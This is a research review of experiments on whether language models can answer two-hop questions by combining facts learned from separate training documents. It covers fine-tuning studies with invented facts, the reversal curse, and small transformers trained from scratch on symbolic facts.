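# Can language models combine facts that never appear together in one training document?

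## What it means to combine facts from separate documents

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting what comes next. It can repeat many of the facts that its training text stated plainly. Researchers have reached conflicting answers about whether it can also combine two facts that never appeared together in a single document. For example, a model may correctly name a man's wife and, given her name, the city where she was born, but still give the wrong city when asked where the man's wife was born.

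People had this problem before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, connected two sets of medical articles. In one, researchers had reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous. In the other, they had reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Nobody had yet suggested in print that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, later described the general pattern, in which some articles link A to B, others link B to C, and the two groups neither cite each other nor are cited together. Anyone who read both groups could infer that A is linked to C, but specialists tend to read only one.

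The evidence supported the prediction fairly well. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, pointed to a controlled trial on 32 patients at Albany Medical College. According to the trial's full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from about 31 minutes to about 46 after six weeks. Only patients with the primary form of the condition benefited, not those whose symptoms were secondary to another disease. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, reports that Gordon and Lindsay found the same link in 1996 with computer-based tools, though they already knew what they were looking for.

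A language model trained on the medical literature would have both halves of Swanson's argument in its training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this kind of discovery as well suited to machines because it takes more reading than any person can do, but warns that most possible paths between concepts are scientifically meaningless. Swanson and Smalheiser likewise aimed to identify a link worth investigating and left the proof to experiment. The chain is not always two steps long. Small and Garfield (1989), in a letter with the same title as Swanson's, suggested that a third group of papers, on various aspects of blood, might lie between the fish-oil papers and the Raynaud papers.

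### The same problem with two invented facts

Medical hypotheses make poor test questions for a model, because the right answer may take years to establish. Experimenters prefer facts that chain with certainty. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up people and places for a fine-tuning experiment, so that no model could have met them before. Two of their facts will serve as the running example:

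- Russ is married to Hay.
- Hay was born in Showing.

Each of these is an atomic fact, a single statement linking one entity to another by a relation. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires both facts. The first hop goes from Russ to Hay, and the second goes from Hay to Showing. Hay, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity that links the two facts. If *s* gives a person's spouse and *b* gives a person's birthplace, then *s*(Russ) = Hay, *b*(Hay) = Showing, and the answer is *b*(*s*(Russ)).

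The training objective helps explain why a model might know both facts and miss the answer. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it passes the tokens so far through a stack of layers in a fixed order, called a forward pass, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Hay" a probability of 0.01 after "Russ is married to", the loss there is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. The weights come to store a fact by changing until the right word is likely in the right place.

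When the two facts are in separate documents, the first document trains the model to predict Hay after Russ, and the second trains it to predict Showing after Hay. No document contains both Russ and Showing, so no term in the loss depends on how likely Showing is when the text is about Russ. A model that had memorised both documents without connecting them would have just as low a loss on them as one that could answer the two-hop question.

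If both sentences are instead in one document, in the order given above, Showing follows Russ in the same text, and training can teach the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. Balesni and colleagues speculate that this is why models do better with facts that share a document. Every experiment in this area therefore has to watch for co-occurrence, the appearance of two facts or entities in the same training document.

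A model could still learn to make the connection. Ordinary text is full of chained descriptions such as "the singer's wife" or "the capital of her home country". A general mechanism for chaining facts might lower the loss on those passages and then also work for Russ and Showing. But training does not guarantee that the model learns such a mechanism. Even if the training data includes two-hop questions with their answers, the loss depends only on the answer, as Balesni and colleagues note, so memorising the answer lowers it as much as working it out would.

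Training on single facts also doesn't match what the two-hop question requires. The word "Hay" is in the input when the model trains on "Hay was born in Showing", but not in the two-hop question, so the later layers have to work from the internal representation of Hay that the earlier layers produced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on symbolic facts. They argue that single facts don't train the later layers to do this, because the network has already found the answer by that point and the later layers only have to turn it into output.

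The fixed order of the layers may be a further obstacle. Earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly within a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the marriage is stored around the 20th layer and the birthplace around the 10th. By the time the model has identified Hay, the forward pass is already past the layers that store her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues point out that layer order cannot fully explain the failures if models nearly always fail, because with facts scattered evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, and more than half if the model stores some facts twice.

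### Prompt, written steps or immediate answer

How hard the question is depends a great deal on where the facts are and on what the model may write before it answers.

Combining two facts is easiest for a model when both are in the prompt, because it doesn't have to recall either one from its weights. Attention, the part of each layer that lets one position draw on the others, gives it access to both sentences at once, so it only has to connect them.

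Alternatively, the facts may be only in the weights while the model is free to write out its steps, a practice known as chain of thought (CoT). This lets the model split a two-hop question into two single-hop ones. Asked where Russ's spouse was born, it might write that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the input for every later forward pass, and the second lookup looks much like the sentence from training.

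In the hard case, the model has to answer immediately, using only facts stored in its weights. The experimenter tells it to name the city and write nothing else, so it must complete both hops internally before answering. Researchers call this implicit inference, latent reasoning or no-CoT reasoning. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) defines it as answering in a single forward pass when the question doesn't mention the bridge entity. The rest of this report is mainly about implicit inference, because this is where the evidence conflicts.

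*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model draws on facts from training that are not in the prompt. In its example, one training document states that a company named Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The model must then answer a question about the weather as Latent AI's chatbot would, from a prompt that mentions neither Pangolin nor German. Replying in German depends on combining the two documents, even though the task is to act on the conclusion rather than to give a name.

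Balesni and colleagues care whether a model writes "Hay" before "Showing" because, if models had to write down even a two-step inference, people could monitor more complex reasoning by reading it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, add a practical concern about correcting what models know. If a model stores "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" separately, an engineer who corrects Hay's birthplace will leave the old answer to the two-hop question in place.

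### Measuring the failure

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is uninformative if the model never knew Hay's birthplace to begin with. The standard measure therefore sets such cases aside. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces it to Press and colleagues, who tested the GPT-3 family of models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts and named the result the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers wrongly, among those whose two single facts it answers correctly:

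compositionality gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

Suppose a model is asked 100 two-hop questions, knows both facts for 80 of them, and answers 32 of those 80 correctly. It fails to combine the facts in the other 48, so the gap is 48 ÷ 80, or 60%. The calculation excludes the 20 questions with a missing fact. Yang and colleagues report the complement, which they call latent composability and which would be 40% here. The denominator matters when comparing figures, since the same 48 failures are 48% of all 100 questions.

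The gap between recalling facts and combining them is easy to find in small models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models recalled nearly every individual fact in 20 chains but completed only about half of the chains. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

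But part of a measured gap may come from unreliable recall rather than a failure to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model can get a single fact right once without having reliable access to it. Suppose a model recalls any given fact 90% of the time, independently each time, and combines whatever it recalls without error. It would recall both facts needed for a two-hop question only 81% of the time, so it would fail about 19% of two-hop questions even if it had already answered both single-fact questions correctly. The paper proposes counting a fact as known only if the model answers consistently across several phrasings. Some failures to combine remain after this correction, and their rates could differ by more than 40 percentage points between two training recipes whose stability on single facts differed by less than two.

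### Two ways to be misled

A correct answer can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can infer the answer by combining her birth year, 1984, with the fact that the United States hosted that year's Games. It could also answer correctly because her name and "United States" often appear together in text, or because "United States" is a common way to finish a phrase about a country. Both are shortcuts, ways to reach the right answer without the inference. The sign of a shortcut is that the model can still answer correctly after the experimenter removes part of the question, such as the actress's name. When Yang and colleagues examined an earlier set of test questions, they judged 85% of them prone to shortcuts.

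Guessing is the simplest shortcut, so a score means little unless it is compared with the chance level, the score a model would get without connecting the question to the facts. If an experiment uses 50 invented cities equally often, a model that has learned only that the answer is one of those cities will be right 2% of the time. Accuracy can also hide partial progress, because an answer that has become more likely still counts as wrong until it is the most likely one. Balesni and colleagues therefore also compare the model's loss on the correct answers with its loss on the same answers shuffled at random among the questions. If the two losses are equal, the model is not using the name "Russ" to predict the city.

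Using invented facts in separate documents rules out most of these false successes, but Balesni and colleagues warn that the experimental set-up can itself cause a model to fail. A model normally learns facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast and varied body of text. If an experimenter adds a few hundred facts afterwards, in a short round of fine-tuning, the model may store them differently. In Balesni and colleagues' own data, each bridge entity appears in exactly two atomic facts and one two-hop fact, which they concede may put too little pressure on the model to learn to chain facts instead of memorising answers. Small networks trained from scratch on symbols avoid the mixture of old and new knowledge, but they are even less like the models that people use.

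An experiment designed to avoid one of the two errors is more exposed to the other. Models learn real facts through ordinary training, but developers rarely disclose the training data, so outsiders can only estimate which entities have appeared together. Invented facts let the experimenter fully control what appears together, but it remains unclear whether the model would have handled those facts better if it had learned them in the ordinary way.

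## Fine-tuning experiments with invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets for their fine-tuning experiments, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. Each triplet yields four question-and-answer pairs. In this case, one pair asks who Russ is married to, and another asks where Hay was born. The other two ask where Russ's spouse was born, once with an answer that goes through Hay and once with just the answer "Showing". They phrased each pair in 30 ways, because earlier work suggested that varied wording gets a model to learn the fact and not just the sentence.

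The training data included all four pairs for 450 of the triplets, so that training would encourage the model to chain facts. For the other 243, it included only the two single-fact pairs, and the experimenters kept the two-hop questions for the test. The first group supplied 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 training items and the second 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580, for a total of 68,580.

The main advantage of this design is that it rules out shortcuts, so a model that names the right cities more often than it would by chance must have combined the two facts.

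### Good recall, chance-level combination

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024. All four learned the single facts essentially perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the middle step. When they had to name the city straight away, their accuracy was at chance.

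The test conditions made the task somewhat easier. Every prompt included 20 example questions with answers, and the two open models could choose only among cities that were correct answers somewhere in the test set. For those two models, the loss on the right answers stayed nearly identical to the loss on shuffled answers throughout training, so they showed not even a slight preference for the right city.

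The model was tested on the single facts with the same questions it had trained on, so its perfect accuracy there could reflect memorised sentences. Memorisation is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the model also did well with CoT, where it has to retrieve both facts in a new setting to write out the chain.

Without CoT, Llama 3 8B stayed at chance when the experimenters removed the written-out chains from the training data, and again when they removed all two-hop examples and left only single facts. It remained accurate on single facts in both cases, but its answers with CoT got much worse, so the model needed examples to combine these facts even when it could write out the steps. Among the closed models, GPT-4o did worse with CoT than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the cause is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which other researchers had found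 to teach GPT-4o new knowledge less well.

### Two attempts to force the connection

To test whether the order of the layers was the obstacle, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in stages. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally every layer on the two-hop examples. They ran the cycle twice to limit how much each stage erased of the one before. A comparison model went through the same stages with no layers frozen.

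The loss on the immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model less accurate on single facts and on questions with CoT, so the model tested knew the facts less well. Still, if the order of storage had been the only obstacle, the immediate answers should have improved clearly.

Their other attempt went after the training signal. The experimenters added a term to the ordinary loss that penalised the model for failing to identify Hay on the way to Showing:

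total loss = language-modelling loss + *c* × bridge loss

The bridge loss used the network's internal state after the tenth of its 32 layers, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, here "Russ's spouse". One version turned that state into a prediction and penalised the model unless the prediction was "Hay". The other rewarded similarity between the state and the vector that represents "Hay" in the network's input. The constant *c* set the weight of this extra term.

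On the training questions, the model learned to satisfy the bridge loss completely. On two-hop questions about unfamiliar couples, its internal state was about as far from the correct spouse as expected by chance, at the very point where it had been trained to represent the spouse. Yet the model could answer "Who is Russ married to?" without error. It had apparently memorised which name to produce for each training question. This result is more informative than the unchanged accuracy because it places the failure at the first hop.

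Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term rewarded the model for finding Hay, but not for using her to look anything up. The cause, they guess, is that the network represents Hay differently when she is the answer to a question than when she is its subject, and the model has to use her in both roles to answer a two-hop question immediately.

### Facts side by side

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the held-out two-hop questions without CoT when the two facts appeared in the same training document, with Hay's birthplace stated after her marriage. It did about as well when a few irrelevant details about the couple's height and climbing trips separated the two facts. Putting facts about three other couples between them lowered the accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

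Balesni and colleagues count this as implicit two-hop reasoning. That seems generous, since they also suggest that a shared document lets training link Russ to Showing directly, which is the kind of shortcut the main experiment was designed to exclude.

A separate, cleaner test involved no fine-tuning. The experimenters put the relevant triplet in Llama 3 8B's prompt along with ten others, shuffled the facts, and asked for an immediate answer. The model again scored above zero, so it can evidently carry out two steps in a single forward pass when it doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights.

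Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found no such benefit from putting facts side by side. They invented people with names like XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor, gave each a birth year between 1991 and 2010, and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model until it answered more than 90% of the training questions correctly. The model then had to draw a conclusion from two of the facts. For example, it had to work out when XenoGlimmer was born, given that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year as BlissfulHarbor and that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010. The results for the three simpler tasks, in percent correct, were as follows:

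| What the model must infer | Guessing | Facts in separate documents | Facts side by side in training | Facts in the prompt | Trained to write out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, from their two years | 50.0 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| One person's year, from another's year and the fact that they match | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Whether two people match, given that each matches a third | 50.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

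Four other models showed the same pattern. Adding 10,000 examples of finished inferences hardly helped either, with scores of 56%, 7.5% and 59.5% on the three tasks.

The last column of the table is surprising because CoT helped on only one task out of three, whereas in Balesni and colleagues' experiment it let the models succeed. Hu and colleagues checked the written steps and found that the model recalled birth years correctly about 90% of the time, but never correctly named a person who shared a birth year with someone else. The form of the training text is a likely reason. In the examples they give, the model learned these matches from yes-or-no questions that already named both people, such as whether XenoGlimmer and MeadowGlitter were born in the same year, so it never had to produce one name from the other. On the two tasks where CoT didn't help, the model probably lacked the first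 hop in a usable form, so the scores are weak evidence about whether it could combine facts that it did have.

That may also partly explain why the two studies got different results for facts that share a document. Balesni and colleagues' model learned to answer "Who is Russ married to?" with a name, and it was also trained on completed two-hop examples for 450 other couples. Hu and colleagues' model had neither advantage in the side-by-side condition. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so this explanation is a guess.

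There was one small exception. When the model learned an invented person's birth year in English and, separately, the translation of that person's name, it gave the right year in the other language 9.6% of the time on average, against 5% for guessing. German had the highest rate, at 18%, but some of that may come from the resemblance between the names, since the German version of XenoGlimmer is XenoSchimmer.

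### One invented fact joined to one real fact

Balesni and colleagues' most important variation kept the first fact invented but took the second from the real world. They taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who doesn't exist, has Scala as her favourite programming language. Then they asked who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to recall from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

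They built 17 small datasets in this way, each with around 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question across them. The training contained no two-hop examples. On average across the datasets, the models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without CoT, the models answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, and their loss was also well below the loss for shuffled answers.

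If the models had combined their facts freely, they should have reached about 64% accuracy (0.99 × 0.65). They reached 20%, roughly a third of that. That fraction is only a rough measure, though. Multiplying the two averages introduces little error, because the models recalled the invented facts almost perfectly. Guessing matters more, since a lucky guess about a release year or a country counts towards both the 65% and the 20%. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of entity, so the average doesn't describe any particular kind of question. And a model that can say who created Scala when asked directly may not recall it when the question is worded differently.

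Balesni and colleagues consider the result definitive because, they argue, no shortcut could have produced it. If it rested on the birthplace dataset alone, I would have a small reservation. The example from that dataset gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country from the name.

A model could answer some questions in that dataset from the surname alone, but that can't explain the results for programming languages, which a surname doesn't help predict.

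The experiment followed a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. In their example, a model learns from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and then correctly answers that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In their explanation, some components of the network store the new fact as changes to their weights. Components before and after these, learned in pretraining, query the stored fact and process the result. On this account, fine-tuning only has to store the fact where the existing components can retrieve it. Balesni and colleagues caution that these results cover a single type of link, such as the link between a person and a city.

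The layers in which a model stores a fact also matter. Feng and colleagues report that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that facts learned in early layers generalise differently from those learned in late ones. This fits the argument about layer order, since a fact has to be in the early layers to serve as the first hop and in the late layers to serve as the second. Balesni and colleagues always used the invented fact for the first hop, so their 20% figure doesn't measure how well a new fact would work as the second.

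Older models failed at a similar task. The 2023 survey *Language Model Behavior* describes an experiment in which pretraining on "A robin is a bird" did not make a model more likely to predict that robins can fly. Models could make the inference when the prompt included that sentence.

It is still unclear why one real fact helps so much. Balesni and colleagues checked the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of rewordings, and none of these explained the difference. Storage of fine-tuned facts in some incompatible form is not a sufficient explanation either, because here a fine-tuned fact did combine with a pretrained one. The bridge entities also differ in familiarity. Scala appears throughout pretraining text, as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, while Hay appears in only two facts. An experimenter could test whether this matters by training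 the model on dozens of facts about each invented spouse before asking where the spouses were born.

### The chatbot that answers in German

An earlier experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which featured Latent AI and its Pangolin chatbot, used two invented facts and still found slight success. They made up seven chatbots, each with a simple task, such as answering in German or giving a country's international calling code. In the easier version of the test, the prompt named the chatbot, so the model needed only one fact. GPT-3 scored at most 6% after training on 300 identical copies of each description, against 2% with no fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. It scored 17% after training on 300 different wordings of each description.

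In the two-document version, the prompt named only the company, and the best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. This figure averages seven tasks, so a model that did one task perfectly and failed the other six would have scored 14%. Success was uneven. With one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions that called for it, and Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this.

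The 9% and the chance-level scores for Russ and Hay don't necessarily conflict. GPT-3 could already write German, so the last step relied on a skill from pretraining, much as the question about Scala relied on a fact from it. The training data also contained ten times as many wordings of each description, as well as demonstrations of three other chatbots doing their own tasks.

### Facts that work in only one direction

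While working on the chatbots, the same group noticed that a model trained on a sentence naming the mayor of a town could not name the mayor when given the office. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this separately in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and described some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") and others with the description first. Each of these two groups had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way.

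The largest GPT-3 model did well only when the question followed the order of the training text. After training with the description first, it supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. After training with the name first, it supplied the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 0.0% of the time. The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it showed no partial knowledge either. Larger datasets, other models and other training settings gave the same result.

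A similar asymmetry appears with real facts. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

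For two-hop questions, this means a model must be able to recall each fact in the direction the question requires. If a model had learned only that Hay is married to Russ, it might fail to get from Russ to Hay, and the failure would look like an inability to combine facts. This direction problem can't explain Balesni and colleagues' main result, because they trained and tested both facts in the same direction. It may well have affected Hu and colleagues' models, and they note the connection.

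The reversal curse also bears on whether fine-tuning is a fair test of how models use ordinary knowledge. Balesni and colleagues note that researchers have found it in models pretrained on ordinary text, in models pretrained on artificial text, and in models fine-tuned on invented facts. They take this as a sign that pretraining and fine-tuning store knowledge in similar ways. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only one behaviour. Their own experiment with Scala shows that a model can combine a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one where it fails with a second fine-tuned fact, and a difference of that kind would make fine-tuning a misleading guide.

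Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the ordinary objective but trained on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. The resulting models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. This method gives the model practice in the missing direction, so it does not show that the model can work out the reverse of a fact it has seen in only one order.

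### Recall is not enough

In all these experiments, a model can state a new fact and still be unable to use it. This may depend partly on the kind of text it was trained on. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) compares two kinds of text about the same invented facts, such as which animal a city is famous for. LLaMA and Gemma models trained on plain narrative text did poorly on reasoning questions, including two-hop questions like which animal the capital of the invented country Andoria is famous for, while models trained on what the paper calls referencing text did reasonably well. The paper concludes that the models learned which words appear together from the narrative text, but learned the facts from the referencing text. Balesni and colleagues' 30 wordings might not have avoided this problem, because every one of them put the same two names together in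 a question and its answer.

When the model retrieves a fact may also matter. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* presents a technique for copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, which shows where the new knowledge takes effect. The model sometimes adds the new information while reading the entity's name and sometimes recalls it only at the last position, just before answering. Some facts need both routes, while either one is enough for others. A fact recalled only just before the answer would probably come too late to serve as the first of two hops.

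Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tried to predict which known facts a model can use to generalize from new ones. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent each place is in, and assigned an arbitrary animal to each answer, for example "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. They then taught the model that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel is a crab, and taught it the corresponding emblems of many other places, without mentioning continents. If the model also gave "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data, it must have relied on what Paris and Munich have in common.

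Before the fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear classifier, which can only weight and add up numbers, could read the continent from the network's internal state at a place's name. Across 70 relations, this measure predicted how well the new labels carried over to unfamiliar places, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models. The model's ability to recall the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Linear readability still predicted the carry-over after they controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the names occur in pretraining text.

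The models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. A model that wrongly matched Munich with the zebra was treating Munich as if it were in Asia. The classifier's top three guesses accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled. The model's own top three answers to the original question accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if a model can build on them and "inert" if it can only recall them. The distinction would help explain why models that knew 65% of the real facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiment answered only 20% of the two-hop questions. But their evidence is correlational, and their task attaches new labels to old knowledge and does not require a model to combine two new facts. Their classifier could be used to check whether Showing is readable from the network's state at the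 word "Hay" after fine-tuning, but they applied it only to relations that the models had learned in pretraining.

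## Small models trained from scratch on artificial facts

Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one about Scala, but not with another invented fact. Balesni and colleagues could not check whether something in the model's pretraining text explained this difference. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a network from scratch on data they generate entirely themselves. They then know exactly which facts are in the training data, how often each appears, and which are ever combined.

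### The standard set-up

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built the set-up that several later studies copied. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all arbitrary symbols. Each entity has 20 of these relations, and each relation links it to a random entity, making 40,000 atomic facts. The facts can't be guessed from the symbols, so the network can only memorise them.

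A two-hop question in this world gives the network three symbols, equivalent to "Russ, spouse, birthplace", and the network has to supply the fourth. Each atomic fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, so there are about 800,000 possible two-hop facts.

Wang and colleagues reserved 2,000 of the atomic facts, or 5%, and never used them in a two-hop training example. The network trained on all 40,000 atomic facts singly, and on a random sample of the two-hop facts that can be built from the other 38,000. A ratio describes the size of that sample:

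φ = two-hop facts in training ÷ atomic facts available to build them

At φ = 7.2, the training set has 273,600 two-hop facts, about 38% of the roughly 722,000 that the 38,000 atomic facts allow. The rest can be used as test questions, which require new combinations of facts that the network has been trained to combine with others. A harder test, called out-of-distribution composition, combines two of the reserved facts, which the network has learned only individually.

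### Success after a long delay

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of the training questions correctly, but its score on new combinations of practised facts had not yet exceeded 9.2%. With further training, that score rose to nearly 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking" and first observed it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks.

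Grokking did not help with the reserved facts, and accuracy on out-of-distribution composition was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned the practised combinations in fewer steps but also failed to combine the reserved facts.

The higher the ratio φ, the shorter the delay before the network generalised. Wang and colleagues tried values from 5.4 to 18, and at 18 the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. But at that ratio, about 95% of all possible two-hop facts are in the training set, which leaves little to infer. Adding entities at a fixed ratio enlarged the training set but did not change the pattern, so Wang and colleagues argue that the composition of the data matters here, not its size.

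They explain the effect by counting the facts the network has to store. At φ = 7.2, a network that memorises everything stores 313,600 facts. One that chains facts stores only the 40,000 atomic facts, plus a second copy, in its later layers, of those used as second hops, for a total of at most 80,000. Raising φ increases the number of facts that memorising requires but hardly changes the number that chaining requires. Training also includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. If this account is right, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay, and it did.

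### Comparing facts is easier than chaining them

The same kind of network did not have this limitation when the task was to compare two facts. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to compare pairs of entities, for example to tell which was younger. This time they left 10% of the facts out of the training comparisons. After a similar delay, the network could also compare entities using those facts.

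When comparing two people's ages, the network can retrieve both at the same time from the same place, so a fact it learned separately is already stored where it is needed. A two-hop question requires it to identify the spouse before it can look up the birthplace.

Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed at a similar task, deciding whether two people share a birth year, even after training on 10,000 examples that included the conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained their network on about 130,000 comparisons and continued long after it had memorised them. Hu and colleagues may therefore have used too few examples or stopped training too early, though the two studies' models also differed in size and prior training.

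In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the reserved values out of the training data and included only some comparisons involving them. To compare two entities whose ages were missing, the network had to connect them through two others whose ages were in the training data. It answered correctly 99.3% of the time and had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at most 37.3% with thousands of the relevant facts in their prompts. Guessing would score 33.3%. These are 2024 models, and the small network had trained on those facts for a long time, so we can infer little from this comparison about what a larger model could learn from the same training.

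### Which hop needs the practice

Wang and colleagues' test of out-of-distribution composition used reserved facts for both hops, so the model's failure could have come from either one. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They used the same number of entities, relations and facts, and sorted the test questions into four types according to whether each fact had appeared in any two-hop training example. A fact is labelled "I" (in-distribution) if it had and "O" (out-of-distribution) if it had not. The labels are written in hop order, so an OI question has an unpractised first fact and a practised second one.

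The table below applies their design to Russ and Hay. In every row, the training data also includes each fact on its own. The last row shows a separate experiment, in which Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position only.

| Question type | Two-hop training examples that use "Russ is married to Hay" | Two-hop training examples that use "Hay was born in Showing" | Can the network say where Russ's spouse was born? |
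|---|---|---|---|
| II | Who employs Russ's spouse? | Where was Ann's sister (Hay) born? | Yes, after a delay |
| OI | None | Where was Ann's sister (Hay) born? | Yes, after a longer delay |
| IO | Who employs Russ's spouse? | None | No |
| OO | None | None | No |
| Second fact used only as a first hop | Who employs Russ's spouse? | Who is the mayor of Hay's birthplace? | No |

The network can use a fact as a first hop without having practised it in any two-hop example. To use a fact as a second hop, it needs training examples in which that same fact is the second hop. Practice with Hay's birthplace as a first hop didn't help the network use it as a second hop at all. Questions that didn't involve the removed facts were unaffected. The more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the earlier the network learned to use it that way in new questions. In three-hop questions, too,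 only the first hop could be an unpractised fact.

The network's success on OI questions depends on its training data. In the main experiment, 95% of the atomic facts were available for two-hop training examples. The network still learned to answer OI questions when that share was 80%, but not when it was 50% or 30%. It also failed when Ye and colleagues left out the single statements of the practised facts. They think the network succeeds because training, as a side effect, brings its representations of unpractised facts into line with those of practised ones, not because it has learned a general rule. A larger network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also learned to answer OI questions, but its accuracy fluctuated widely during training.

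Training on single facts was not necessary for II questions. A network trained only on two-hop examples still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer. In a related experiment, the network at first got some single facts right that its training data had never stated, then lost that ability while its two-hop answers kept improving. A network can therefore answer a two-hop question without being able to state the facts behind it, and the compositionality gap does not count such cases.

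These results suggest that a small network would also have failed under the conditions of the fine-tuning experiments. Balesni and colleagues' held-out couples were OO cases, because the training data stated their marriages and birthplaces only as separate facts. The ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, φ, was also much lower than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Each of the 450 couples used for practice supplied two atomic facts and one two-hop fact, so φ was 0.5, about a tenth of the lowest value that Wang and colleagues tried for two-hop questions.

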